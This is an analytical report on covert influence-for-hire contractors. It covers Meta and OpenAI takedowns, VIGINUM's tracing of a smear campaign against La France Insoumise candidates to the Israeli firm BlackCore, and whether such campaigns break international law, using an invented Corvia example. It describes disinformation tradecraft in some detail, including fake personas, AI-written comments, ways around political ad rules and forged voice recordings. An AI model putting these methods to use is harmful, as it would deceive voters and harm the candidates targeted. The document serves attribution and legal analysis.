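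Meta removed 144 accounts, pages and groups that it attributed to a joint campaign by the Russian public relations firm US-Media and its more visible partner, ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. The campaign targeted Moldova, Ukraine, the United States and several African countries, and combined propaganda with opinion polling. A fictitious research institute asked Moldovans leading questions, and the operators then advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics. In the United States, they placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on websites that publish for a fee. They ran a survey at the same time to find out whether Americans viewed him favourably.

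Meta wrote that ANO Dialog coordinated the campaign "alongside" US-Media. This is a stronger link to a state than in most contractor cases, but it does not establish who paid the firm, who chose the targets or whether any official approved them.

In the last case, the operators were freelancers in France and Spain rather than a company. They ran 24 pages and 14 accounts aimed at French readers and at seven African countries, including Mali, Chad and Senegal. The pages had about 184,200 followers, compared with about 8,000 for the US-Media campaign. To get around Meta's rules on political advertising, the freelancers first bought patriotic advertisements with no political content, then showed political posts to people who had followed the pages. These posts supported military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel and attacked Ukraine.

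Meta concluded that the freelancers were "likely working on behalf of Russian individuals", who used them to hide where the network came from. It did not say who those individuals were or whether they worked for the Russian government. For a target state such as Mali, the two home states are members of the European Union, and the probable clients are, as far as anyone has shown, private persons linked to Russia only by nationality.

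### How often is the client known?

All ten firms below ran cross-border campaigns. Meta removed the networks of eight of them. The entries for LKM and BBS, the advertising agency and the technology company that used Claude, come from Anthropic's records. The entries for New Waves, Ureputation and LT Media rely on the dashboard's summaries.

| Contractor | Home state | Client named? | State link alleged? | Evidence published |
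|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedes Group, 2019 | Israel | No | No | Totals and sample posts |
| New Waves and Newave, 2019 | Egypt and the UAE | No | No, though posts promoted the UAE | Totals, including about $167,000 of advertising |
| Ureputation, 2020 | Tunisia | No | No | Totals, including about $331,000 of advertising |
| Estraterra, 2020 | Canada | No | Only to former government employees in Ecuador | Totals, including about $1.38 million of advertising |
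| CLS Strategies, 2020 | United States | Not by Facebook, but a public contract names Bolivia's interim government | Yes, for the Bolivian work | Totals, the contract and Stanford's study of the pages |
| STOIC, 2024 | Israel | Not by Meta or OpenAI, but the press named an Israeli ministry | Yes, by the press; the minister denied it | Totals, sample posts and four web domains |
| LT Media, 2024 | Vietnam | No | No | Totals, including about $1.2 million of advertising |
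| LKM, 2026 | France | No | No | Figures on its articles and personas |
| BBS, 2026 | Turkey | No | Only an apparently unsuccessful bid for a Malaysian contract | Figures and quotations from its own documents |
| US-Media, 2026 | Russia | ANO Dialog, as coordinator | Yes | Totals, sample images and technical indicators |

Three of the ten cases have a known or probable client, each with a qualification. The Bolivian contract covers only one of CLS's target countries, the Israeli ministry denied its part, and Meta called ANO Dialog a coordinator, not a customer. None of the companies that removed the ten networks said outright who had paid for them. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the share of all cases with a known or probable client could be higher or lower.

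All three likely clients are governments or linked to one, but this doesn't show that governments are the trade's main customers, because a private client, such as a shipping company, would leave less evidence for outsiders to find. The CLS contract was public, and Israeli officials talked to reporters about STOIC.

Investigators seem better able to identify the client when a campaign stays within one country. Franklin and colleagues found that the Bangladeshi network had links to people associated with the Awami League, then the governing party, and that the Croatian network had links to the youth wing of the ruling HDZ. *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* lists Panda, a Georgian advertising agency, together with the Georgian government, whose party Panda's network supported. A domestic campaign usually has an obvious beneficiary close to the people running it, but many governments, parties and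 companies may have wanted the result of a cross-border campaign.

### What the records are worth as evidence

Companies choose which takedowns to publish. Meta's 2024 report states that it doesn't cover all of the company's enforcement, and OpenAI calls its case studies a sample. The frequency of reporting has also changed. Meta (2024) lists single announcements in the early years, monthly reports from 2020 and quarterly ones from 2022, while the August 2026 report mainly covers the previous half-year. A government therefore can't infer from a year with few published takedowns that contractors on its territory have stopped working.

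Coverage also depends on which services a contractor uses. Meta can count only networks with accounts on its own apps, so its totals would miss a firm that worked solely on Telegram. AI providers are limited in the same way. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so it sees only the operators there who get around the block. The Chinese status reports described campaigns that ran mainly Chinese models on their own computers, where no American provider could see them. The published cases therefore overrepresent contractors who chose American products.

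The companies are cautious about names, presumably because a mistake could damage an innocent firm and bring a lawsuit. "Links to individuals in Russia" doesn't mean that the Russian government was involved. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) does not name the marketing company that OpenAI suspected of running the Russian operation with the gambling advertisements. OpenAI did name STOIC in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), but noted that it had technically disrupted the activity, not the company. This caution makes the names that do appear more credible, but it also means that a home state can read a record about one of its own firms without learning which firm to investigate.

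Outsiders can check only part of what the companies say. Meta publishes technical indicators from its cases, and OpenAI listed four web domains that STOIC used. Researchers can use these to find the fake websites and confirm that they existed. But Meta and OpenAI keep the login records, payment details and uploaded documents that tie a website to a firm. Governments may get more than the public does. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had shared information on its October 2026 cases with the relevant authorities.

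The companies that publish takedown reports also have interests at stake. One of the Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report attacked the construction of data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other appeared to be connected to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT's security. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a court would still want evidence from another source.

### From a traced account to a responsible state

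Takedown records provide technical attribution, which uses data and documents to trace an operation to a person, firm or place. Political attribution is a government's public decision to blame another state. The government can rely on secret intelligence and needs to convince only its own ministers and perhaps its allies. Legal attribution treats conduct as the act of a state under the law of state responsibility, and it requires proof of a particular relationship between the state and the people who acted.

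Attribution in the case of the freelancers in France and Spain has reached only the technical stage. If France announced that Russia was behind them, that would be a political attribution. For a legal attribution, France would have to show that the unnamed "Russian individuals" were officials or had another legally recognised relationship with the Russian state.

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, has no single standard of proof, but it sets a very high one for the gravest charges. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence that the acts had taken place and that they were attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

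The court would probably require less proof for a network of fake newspapers than for genocide, but it has never ruled on an influence operation, so nobody can say how much less. Its treatment of technical evidence in an ordinary military dispute isn't encouraging for a state trying to prove responsibility. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. The United States showed that other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. In the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Similar evidence links the freelancers' network to known Russian operations, which used the same advertising material at the same time.

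The court also considers where evidence comes from. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's conduct in the Congo, it said it would be wary of material from a single source and would prefer accounts made at the time by people with direct knowledge. By this test, the work reports that contractors typed into ChatGPT could be valuable, if a state could obtain the originals and show who wrote them. A company's published summary would count for less, since nobody can cross-examine it. The court also warned in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that widespread reports of a fact can turn out to come from one source. Meta and OpenAI both identified STOIC, but both had used earlier research by DFRLab, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

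A target state can draw on the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim often can't get direct proof from another state's territory. The court allowed the victim to rely more freely on inference, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The US-Media case might be a starting point for such an argument, because Meta named both the firm and its state-linked partner. OpenAI's Chinese case would be harder to use. The company is anonymous, its link to the posts is only "likely", and nobody has shown that a provincial government asked for them.

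Takedown records are better evidence of what a home state knew. Facebook publicly named Archimedes in 2019 and Meta named STOIC in 2024, so by then Israel could hardly claim to be unaware of firms in Tel Aviv selling this service. Canada and the United States could hardly claim ignorance either after Facebook named Estraterra and CLS in 2020. A government in this position could still answer that the company had named a firm without providing evidence usable in court.

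## How did France trace an election smear campaign to an Israeli firm?

VIGINUM, a French government service created in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference, investigated a smear campaign against three candidates in France's municipal elections. It concluded that BlackCore, an Israeli outfit, was probably responsible, but could not find out who had hired BlackCore. In 2026 VIGINUM published its technical evidence on BlackCore, in more detail than platforms usually give about influence contractors.

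### The campaign

All three candidates belonged to La France Insoumise (LFI, or France Unbowed), a hard-left party that supports the Palestinian cause. Sébastien Delogu was running for mayor in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. Voting took place on 15 and 22 March. Between 9 and 19 February, the operators set up four websites aimed at the party and its candidates.

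On one site, "Sophie's Blog", a woman who claimed to have worked for Delogu accused him of rape. Someone put up leaflets around Marseille with QR codes that led to the blog. Delogu went to the police on 2 March, according to a deputy's written question to the government on the Assemblée nationale's website. Another site displayed a letter in which Delogu supposedly offered to sell a calendar of photographs of himself to raise money for Gaza.

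In Toulouse, the operators impersonated Enfance et Partage, a child-protection charity. Their Facebook page copied the charity's posts for a week, then spread a misleading story about a criminal investigation into Piquemal's time as a teacher. Two other Facebook pages attacked Guiraud, mainly for his views on the war in Gaza.

The fourth site, L'Alternative 2026, claimed to help Muslims choose a candidate and listed 108 left-wing politicians, most of them from LFI or backed by it. The operators also created a fake Catholic nationalist movement that warned against the site and a fake revival of Forsane Alizza, a dissolved Islamist group, that praised it. VIGINUM thought the aim was to attract attention and set French people against one another over Islam.

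Le Monde exposed part of the campaign on 9 March. The next day, five days before the first vote, VIGINUM and a security source confirmed that the campaign was foreign, according to AFP's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races* (2026). Most of the fake accounts disappeared soon after Le Monde's article, leaving investigators less to examine.

### How VIGINUM built its case

VIGINUM calls a campaign foreign digital interference if it meets four criteria. The content must be plainly false or misleading, the operators must spread it artificially and on a large scale, a foreign actor must be involved, and the campaign must threaten France's fundamental interests. The foreign actor can be a private company.

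VIGINUM first had to show that the websites belonged together. The operators had hidden the sites' real internet addresses behind Cloudflare, a service that stands between a website and its visitors. But the sites ran on WordPress, whose servers can reply directly to an automated request called a pingback, and the reply reveals the real address. Sophie's Blog and L'Alternative 2026 shared an address, and the operators had registered both on the same day. Images on three of the sites had the same author's name in their metadata, the descriptive data stored in a file. Someone had also uploaded a screenshot of an administrator's desktop to Sophie's Blog, apparently by mistake, and it showed the date in a format that French people don't normally use.

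The fake accounts were easiest to spot by their timing. On 6 March, at least 21 of them posted the same link under one of Piquemal's Facebook posts between 00:01 and 00:02. On X, 403 of the 416 accounts following "Sophie" were created on the same day.

Several clues pointed to Israel. Some image files on L'Alternative 2026 had Hebrew characters in their names. The Catholic movement's TikTok account, which had 112,500 followers, appeared to be located in Israel and had earlier posted anti-Muslim videos in English. After the campaign, two of the fake French Facebook profiles had new names and locations in Israel. Some of the fake accounts had also promoted ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation, but this doesn't show that ELNET requested it. Someone could have planted a Hebrew file name to frame Israelis, but would also have had to plant similar clues on several platforms over many months.

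### From Israel to BlackCore

BlackCore described itself on its website as an "elite influence, cyber, and technology company" that served governments and political campaigns. VIGINUM connected the company to the French operation in three main ways.

The first link between the French campaign and BlackCore was through Angola. VIGINUM found 48 fake accounts with Portuguese-sounding names that promoted Angola's government and ruling party. Accounts from the French campaign had liked some of their posts. One of the 48 had previously used a French name, and several had commented in French on Angolan government announcements. A page on BlackCore's website referred to training for the Angolan government in February 2026.

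BlackCore's advertised methods also matched those used in the French campaign. Its sales material claimed about 1,600 fake personas on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and described joining online communities as part of its strategy. Of 39 accounts that VIGINUM linked to the campaign, 23 had joined the same right-wing Facebook group on 7 September 2025.

The remaining connection was an internet address that one section of BlackCore's website shared with two other domains, electric-marinade.com and omrisystems.com. Those domains led to login pages for what looked like tools for managing fake personas and finding Facebook groups on a chosen subject.

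This evidence is weaker than a payment record or a login from a BlackCore employee. Contractors can rent the same server, buy the same software or take over one another's fake accounts, so each connection has a possible innocent explanation. Together, the connections make BlackCore the most likely contractor. VIGINUM went no further than "probably", and said it could not yet establish exactly which people or companies had run the operation.

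VIGINUM also found that the campaign had very little visibility. It counted only five shares of L'Alternative 2026 on social media, although the operators had paid to place an article about the site on the Associated Press website and others. The fake charity's posts about Piquemal got no reactions.

### What journalists found

Reuters published the first public report to name BlackCore on 13 May, about a month before VIGINUM published its evidence. *Exclusive-France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say* (Stargardter and Satter, 2026) cited three sources familiar with the French inquiry. Reuters could not find BlackCore in Israeli corporate records or confirm where it was based or who ran it. BlackCore did not answer the reporters' messages, and its website and LinkedIn page went offline.

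The French newspaper Libération and Israel's Haaretz instead followed the server, which was in Britain and belonged to a Finnish hosting company. The reporters found the name of Galacticos, a Tel Aviv technology company, on one of the login pages. Galacticos acknowledged that omrisystems.com was connected to a product it was developing, but said nobody had ever used the product (Guiton and Benjakob, 2026, *BlackCore : avant l’opération anti-LFI, une fausse ONG d’aide à la Palestine*). It denied owning or using electric-marinade.com and denied any link to BlackCore. The trail also led to a second Tel Aviv company, SNI Digital, whose executives also denied a connection (Ertel, 2026, *'Attack on our democracy'*).

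Guiton and Benjakob also found traces of "Sadaqah Palestine", a charity that appears never to have existed. Its website used electric-marinade.com's mail server and had a form for card payments. Its Facebook page ran four advertising campaigns aimed at Britain in autumn 2025. The reporters thought it was a trap for people sympathetic to the Palestinians, but could not tell whether the operators wanted their money, their personal data or something else.

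BlackCore's home state is harder to identify because the company was never registered. Israel is the home state only if the people behind BlackCore managed it from Israel or worked there, and the evidence for that is good but mostly technical. One of the tools also appeared under the domain of a company registered in Sweden. VIGINUM noted that an incubator run by a former head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate supported Galacticos. It did not say that he had any part in the campaign, and a retired official's business interests are not acts of the state in any case.

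### Meta's evidence

In its August 2026 report, Meta said it had removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an Israeli network. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, though it had spent only around $100 on advertisements. The network ran pages that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the pages' posts, so that the pages would look popular and reach more people. The operators called this system "Mother-Child".

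Meta linked the network to individuals in Israel and concluded that they were selling influence campaigns, probably to several clients. It did not name the clients or BlackCore.

The evidence linking BlackCore to the campaign comes partly from documents that an unnamed person gave to Reuters, in which BlackCore took credit for a 14-week operation for an African government. When Stargardter and Satter asked Meta about that operation, Meta said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign and had originated in Israel, but again did not identify a culprit. The network in the August report also came from Israel and targeted the French municipal elections, so it is almost certainly the same one.

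BlackCore's documents don't prove that it ran the campaign, because a contractor might claim someone else's work to impress a customer. They are still more persuasive than Team Jorge's list of election victories because Meta could match the operation they described to real accounts. VIGINUM's technical findings also support the attribution to BlackCore. According to Stargardter and Satter's sources, Google and TikTok also found parts of the French campaign on their services. This helps confirm that the campaign took place, but not who ran it.

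### Scotland, New York, Angola and Togo

When VIGINUM presented its findings on 11 June, its chief, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the same methods also appeared to have been used in Angola, Togo, Scotland's elections and New York's 2025 municipal election, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026).

The published evidence is most detailed for Scotland. Between January and May 2026, at least 256 fake accounts left about 1,400 comments on X, mostly under posts by First Minister John Swinney and his Scottish National Party. Swinney responded by asking the British government to give "hostile state online interference" a higher priority, although VIGINUM had linked the comments to a suspected contractor, not to a state.

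The evidence for New York is weaker. A few of the accounts that later took part in the French campaign joined local Facebook groups in October 2025, and two shared posts by mayoral candidate Andrew Cuomo. Meta found that the Israeli network had aimed only "a small cluster" of bots at the race.

VIGINUM and Meta seem to disagree about Angola. VIGINUM described accounts that promoted the government, which would fit BlackCore's apparent work for it, while Meta reported anti-government messaging. They may have looked at different accounts, or BlackCore may have worked for rival clients. Until someone explains the difference, the posts are weak evidence that Angola's government hired BlackCore. The reference to government training on BlackCore's website is better evidence, though it doesn't show that the government ordered fake accounts. Angola and Togo did not immediately respond to Reuters.

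The link to Togo rests partly on a TikTok account that appeared to be located in Israel and promoted the opening of an Israeli hospital in Togo. Meta also found partisan content aimed at Togo, but did not say which party the content favoured.

### The search for the client

Paris prosecutors announced an investigation on 27 May that combined inquiries already under way in Marseille and Toulouse. The suspected offences included election fraud through false news, online advocacy of terrorism, and what Annahar's *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign interference in French municipal elections* (2026) called "criminal association with a foreign power".

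The prosecutors defined foreign interference more narrowly than VIGINUM did. In French criminal law, the term covers only the actions of a foreign state, and the prosecutors said that nobody had reported suspecting one (Stargardter, 2026, *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections*). A foreign company or private individual that ordered the campaign would not be guilty of foreign interference, but might have committed another offence. The same fake websites can therefore count as foreign interference for VIGINUM but not for the prosecutors, depending on who the client was.

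French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said on 11 June that France had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and help find out who was behind the campaign. Israel's foreign ministry had said in May that it was not aware of BlackCore. After Lecornu spoke, Israel's embassy in Paris confirmed the request and denied any intention to interfere in French politics. The embassy said it was waiting for details from the French investigation before Israel conducted its own, L'Orient Today reported.

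France may have known more than it published. Mediacités' *L’État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes* cites a report by Le Canard enchaîné that VIGINUM gave the French intelligence services a fuller document on BlackCore. The same article described BlackCore as close to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. VIGINUM's published findings don't mention such a tie, and closeness to a politician would not prove that he gave an order. Le Canard enchaîné also alleged that the government had redacted and shelved VIGINUM's report. Piquemal asked ministers in the Assemblée nationale whether they would release it, and they released it in June.

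France also has leads that don't depend on Israel. Someone had to put up the leaflets in Marseille, and Delogu's lawyer told Ertel that people on French territory had taken part. If the police found these people, they might learn who paid them, although a contractor could have hired them without saying who the client was.

Nobody has established that the client was foreign. Guiton and Benjakob reported that investigators were considering both French and foreign clients. Piquemal suspects that pro-Israel groups in Toulouse played a part, but offered Ertel no evidence that they had paid for anything. If the client was a French person or company, no state hired BlackCore. Brillant left open the possibility that BlackCore had no client for the French campaign. It might then have acted out of political conviction, or to show future customers what it could do.

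Piquemal is also trying to overturn the election result. He lost the second round by 13,227 votes, with 46.13% to the sitting mayor's 53.87%. In November he took his challenge to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (Cérez, 2026, *Municipales 2026, François Piquemal saisit le Conseil d’État*). The smear campaign had low visibility, so it is hard to argue that it cost him the election. Advertisements mocking him ran on the clothing app Vinted and a regional newspaper's website on the eve of the vote, so they may have reached more people. He told Ertel in June that investigators still hadn't identified who paid for them.

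The evidence supports some parts of the case much better than others:

| Question | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did a covert network smear the three candidates? | Established | VIGINUM's technical findings and Meta's removal of a network that targeted the elections |
| Did people in Israel run it? | Established for at least part of the network | Meta traced it to individuals there |
| Was BlackCore the contractor? | Alleged, with strong but indirect support | VIGINUM's finding and the documents seen by Stargardter and Satter |
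| Were Galacticos and SNI Digital involved? | Alleged | Digital traces; both companies deny a link to BlackCore |
| Did BlackCore run fake accounts for Angola's government? | Alleged | Fake accounts that praised the government and a reference to training |
| Did the Israeli state order or pay for the French campaign? | Unproven | Israel denied any intention to interfere, and VIGINUM identified no client |
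| Who owned or managed BlackCore? | Unknown | VIGINUM could not identify the operators precisely |
| Did the campaign change the result in Toulouse? | Unknown | Its measured visibility was low |
| Who was the client in France, if there was one? | Unknown | VIGINUM found no evidence of the client's identity or nationality |

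## Does a covert influence campaign break international law?

Even if investigators in Paris discovered that a foreign ministry had paid for the smears in Marseille and Toulouse, France would still have to show which rule of international law the ministry had broken. No widely used treaty forbids a state from deceiving another country's voters, so lawyers have to argue from older, more general rules. These rules fairly clearly prohibit a campaign that tricks people out of voting, but lawyers disagree about whether they prohibit lies about a candidate. Few governments have adopted interpretations under which the rules would prohibit using fake citizens to express ordinary opinions.

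Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. France could therefore prove that a ministry ran the whole campaign and still lose if the campaign breached no obligation. Whether a contractor's posts count as a state's conduct is a separate question. To focus on breach, suppose that everything Harbour Lane publishes in Corvia is attributable to Belmark, the invented hiring state.

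### Non-intervention

The rule that lawyers discuss most is the prohibition of intervention. It is part of customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or allows it. The International Court of Justice gave the leading statement of the rule in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and funded the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that an intervention is unlawful if it concerns something a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion, which the court called the "very essence" of the prohibition.

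An election easily meets the first condition, and so does Corvia's vote on the port lease. The condition fails only if the state is not free to choose, for instance because a treaty already binds it.

The second condition is much harder to apply because the court never defined coercion. Denmark has pointed out that neither treaties nor customary law defines it. In the familiar kind of coercion, one state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other refuses. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies presented Qatar with thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and cut off flights and trade. A covert influence campaign rarely works this way. Harbour Lane makes no demands, and Corvia's government may not know the campaign exists.

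Coercion can also mean depriving another state of control over a decision. A hacker who alters the vote count makes no threat, but the voters no longer choose their government. The states that have commented on such a hack seem to agree that it is unlawful intervention, which makes sense only if loss of control counts as coercion. The *Nicaragua* judgment supports the same idea, because the court treated support for the contras, even funding alone, as intervention without pointing to any accompanying demand.

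### Can a lie coerce?

The dispute is about whether deceiving voters takes away a state's control in the way that changing their votes does.

Those who say a covert influence campaign isn't coercion rely on the ordinary meaning of the word. *Prohibition of intervention*, part of an online legal guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, says that influencing a state by persuasion or propaganda is not coercion, even if loss of control is the test. Jens Ohlin, an American law professor, has argued that coercion implies compulsion and that a disinformation campaign compels nobody. A Corvian who reads Harbour Lane's fake newspaper can check the story, ignore it or vote the other way. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, gave two examples of unlawful intervention, both concerning the vote itself: interfering with a country's ability to hold an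 election and manipulating the results.

Baade (2018), in *Fake News and International Law*, makes the most careful case that a covert influence campaign can break international law. People decide on the basis of facts, so someone who feeds them false facts can make one option seem impossible and another unavoidable. In an election, citizens decide for the state, so deceiving them interferes directly with a state decision. If a government also hides its authorship, readers lose information they need to judge whether to trust the story, and Baade counts this as a further sign of a violation. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, goes further and treats disinformation meant to manipulate the population's views as coercion.

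A weakness in Baade's argument is that true facts also close off options. A voter who learns that a candidate took bribes may feel that no choice is left, but nobody would call the newspaper that reported it coercive. If the story were a lie, that would be a good reason to think the liar did something wrong, but it wouldn't show that the lie compelled anyone.

But the narrow view also has an awkward consequence. Belmark would break the law by changing 5,000 votes in the counting software but not by winning the same 5,000 votes with a forged recording, even though Corvia's government would lose power either way.

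Even on Baade's reading, much of what influence contractors produce would be lawful. Baade separates false news from distorted news, which presents true facts in a misleading way, and argues that only false news can coerce. Baade's test case is the 2016 disappearance in Berlin of Lisa, a 13-year-old Russian-German girl. The Russian-funded outlets RT and Sputnik reported the prosecutors' statements accurately but framed the story as evidence that refugees had made German cities unsafe. Baade concludes that this coverage could not have been unlawful intervention, because choosing and framing facts is a form of argument. On this test, LKM's fabricated stories might count as unlawful intervention, but its slanted versions of real journalists' work mostly would not.

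The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations written by independent experts, doesn't settle the question. Its 2017 edition defines coercion as an act designed to deprive another state of "its freedom of choice", a phrase either side could quote. Baade reads the first edition, from 2013, as accepting that false information can coerce, but notes that the second edition seems to have dropped the example.

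### What governments have said

Courts have rarely ruled on the subject, so much depends on how governments interpret the rule. Digital Watch reports that more than 30 countries and two regional groups have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace.

Several of these positions favour the control test. In 2022 Britain's Attorney General defined coercion in terms of depriving a state of control, and added that an act might be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific thing the state had been forced to do. Canada refers to activities that "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome". Australia gives as an example of intervention the use of cyber activities to manipulate an electoral system and alter the results. These positions help a state whose voting machines have been hacked, but they leave open whether a government loses "control" when its citizens believe a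 fake newspaper. Another position, also collected by the CCDCOE, places elections at the core of a state's internal affairs but still requires "some level of coercion", without explaining how much.

Governments also differ on what a wronged state would need to prove. New Zealand requires an intention to deprive the target of control. The African Union holds that a failed attempt at intervention is still unlawful, according to the CCDCOE. Some other governments look at scale or severity. The French campaign's measured visibility was so low that it would probably fail a severity test, but it might still count as an attempt.

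Recent statements have increased the number of national positions more than their precision. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published their positions before the final session of a UN working group in mid-2025, and all three confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace (CADE, *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*). In July 2026, China submitted a paper to the working group's successor, proposing a principle of "respecting digital sovereignty" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). That principle could support a very broad rule against foreign influence.

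How governments respond to covert campaigns against them is also evidence of the law. After Russia's covert campaign in the 2016 US election, President Barack Obama accused Moscow of trying to undermine "established norms of behaviour", and the Treasury imposed sanctions. But in the years that followed, the US government did not say that Russia had violated American sovereignty or any other rule of international law. The United States, Canada and Australia have made covert foreign interference a crime at home. These laws show what governments object to, but a national crime isn't necessarily an international wrong. Almost every country punishes foreign spies, for example, but few lawyers think spying in itself breaks international law.

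*Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* finds that academics, too, still differ significantly on whether the rule suits this problem.

### Sovereignty

A target state could avoid the argument about coercion by relying on sovereignty, a state's right to carry out government functions on its own territory without interference. Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, has suggested that a covert campaign can violate this right if it distorts an election. On this view, states have to tolerate open foreign propaganda, even if it is manipulative, but not foreign state campaigns that hide the source of a message or the identity of the speaker, as the contractors' campaigns typically do.

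Britain regards sovereignty as a principle from which other rules derive, not as a rule that a cyber operation can itself breach. Britain is isolated on this, but the governments that disagree have rarely explained what a rule of sovereignty means for propaganda. France and the Netherlands affirmed in 2019 that sovereignty is a rule, but did not say whether a covert campaign aimed at voters would violate it.

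A covert influence campaign also may not disturb a function of government. Governments print ballots, run polling stations and count votes, but it is citizens who debate the candidates. A fake comment under a politician's post interferes with that debate, and states have not clearly accepted that such interference usurps government functions.

### Self-determination

Ohlin rejects coercion as the basis of a claim but thinks covert campaigns can break a different rule. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, provides that all peoples "freely determine their political status". Ohlin takes this to mean that the members of a political community decide its future among themselves. Foreigners may comment openly, because voters can discount what an outsider thinks. But a foreign government that poses as a group of citizens gains a voice in a decision that isn't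 its own, whether or not its posts are true.

Ohlin's self-determination theory best explains what is wrong with a network of fake citizens, but its legal basis is less secure. Schmitt argues that self-determination protects peoples who are denied self-government, such as those under colonial rule or foreign occupation, and that a people with its own state has already exercised the right. Ohlin's supporters answer that a right to choose a government would be worth little if it ended at independence. Their view seems the better reading of the treaty's text, but it isn't the majority view.

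Contractors could also avoid the theory by hiring real citizens. The unwitting Latin American employees of the Russian-run research centre were locals, so a test based on impersonation would not cover them, even though their readers were just as misled about who was paying.

### Human rights

The same UN treaty protects the right to hold opinions without interference and the right to vote in genuine elections. Van Benthem's *Information Operations under International Law* divides a state's relevant duties into negative duties not to violate rights itself and positive duties to protect people from violations by others.

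Corvia would want to rely on Belmark's negative duty, but human rights treaties mainly protect people in a state's own territory or under its authority. A Corvian reading a fake newspaper at home is usually neither in Belmark nor under its control. Some lawyers would extend the duty to people whose rights a state can affect from afar, but that would widen the treaties' reach in many areas besides influence campaigns.

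The positive duty has more support, but it falls on the target state. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), three former members of parliament argued that Britain had failed to investigate Russian interference or protect its elections from it. The court found credible evidence of a significant and continuing Russian threat. It held that the right to free elections might require a government to take protective measures if there was a real risk that a hostile state would impair the very essence of voters' rights. The difficulty of measuring disinformation's effect didn't excuse a government from acting.

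The three still lost. The court gave Britain wide discretion because there was no consensus on which measures a state should take, and Britain had passed new laws, including a foreign interference offence in 2023. The judgment matters for influence campaigns because the court accepted that outsiders can endanger the right to free elections by influencing voters as well as by tampering with ballots. But Russia wasn't a party to the case, and the court did not rule on what Russia owed British voters.

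Human rights law may be more useful when the client is a private company or a billionaire, because a duty to protect voters doesn't depend on who paid for the campaign. The prohibition of intervention binds only states, so a shipping firm that hired Harbour Lane on its own behalf could not breach it. Bayer (2025), in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, examines interference by powerful private actors and traces the problem to international law's focus on the conduct of states.

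### Three campaigns in Corvia

Three versions of the invented campaign show where these rules differ. In the first, Harbour Lane sends AI-written notices in the name of Corvia's election commission, giving the wrong polling date to districts that oppose the port lease. In the second, it clones a candidate's voice and publishes a fake recording of the candidate accepting a bribe. In the third, it runs a thousand fake Corvian personas who say that the lease brings jobs and that the opposition is incompetent, views that many real Corvians share.

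| Rule | False polling date | Forged recording | Fake citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention, if deception alone can't coerce | Probably breached | Not breached | Not breached |
| Non-intervention, on Baade's reading | Breached | Breached | Probably not breached |
| Sovereignty, on Schmitt's reading | Breached | Breached | Probably breached |
| Self-determination, on Ohlin's reading | Breached | Breached if the source poses as Corvian | Breached |
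| Human rights | The right to vote is at stake, but Belmark may owe Corvians no duty | The same doubt about Belmark's duty | The same doubt, and the harm is harder to show |

Corvia's strongest case rests on the false date. Anyone who believes the notice will find the polling station closed, however carefully they have thought about the lease. The effect is close to deleting them from the electoral register, so even someone who thinks that lies can't coerce has reason to call it intervention. The falsehood is also easy to prove, because the real date is public. But if the notices misled only three people, Corvia would have a weak claim against another state, unless a failed attempt is enough.

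Everyone can still vote after hearing the forged recording, so the case depends on how the dispute about coercion is resolved. The recording could easily do more damage than the false date, which the election commission can correct in an hour. Corvia would also have to prove more. If the candidate had taken a bribe, Belmark could answer that the recording was fake but the accusation was true, and Baade's distinction between false and distorted news would be hard to apply. The blog that accused a Marseille candidate of rape belongs in this middle group, as do the fabricated allegations in BBS's dossiers, if a state turned out to be responsible for them.

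Fake citizens are the hardest case, and they are a standard product. The fake accounts that commented on Scottish politics were similar. A post about jobs may contain nothing false except the identity of the person posting it. In Baade's view, hiding a state source strengthens a case against false news, but the news must still be false. Corvia's lawyers might reply that the network as a whole makes a false factual claim, that a thousand more Corvians support the lease than really do. This argument is reasonable because the client is trying to fake popularity, but no government seems to have adopted it in a legal statement.

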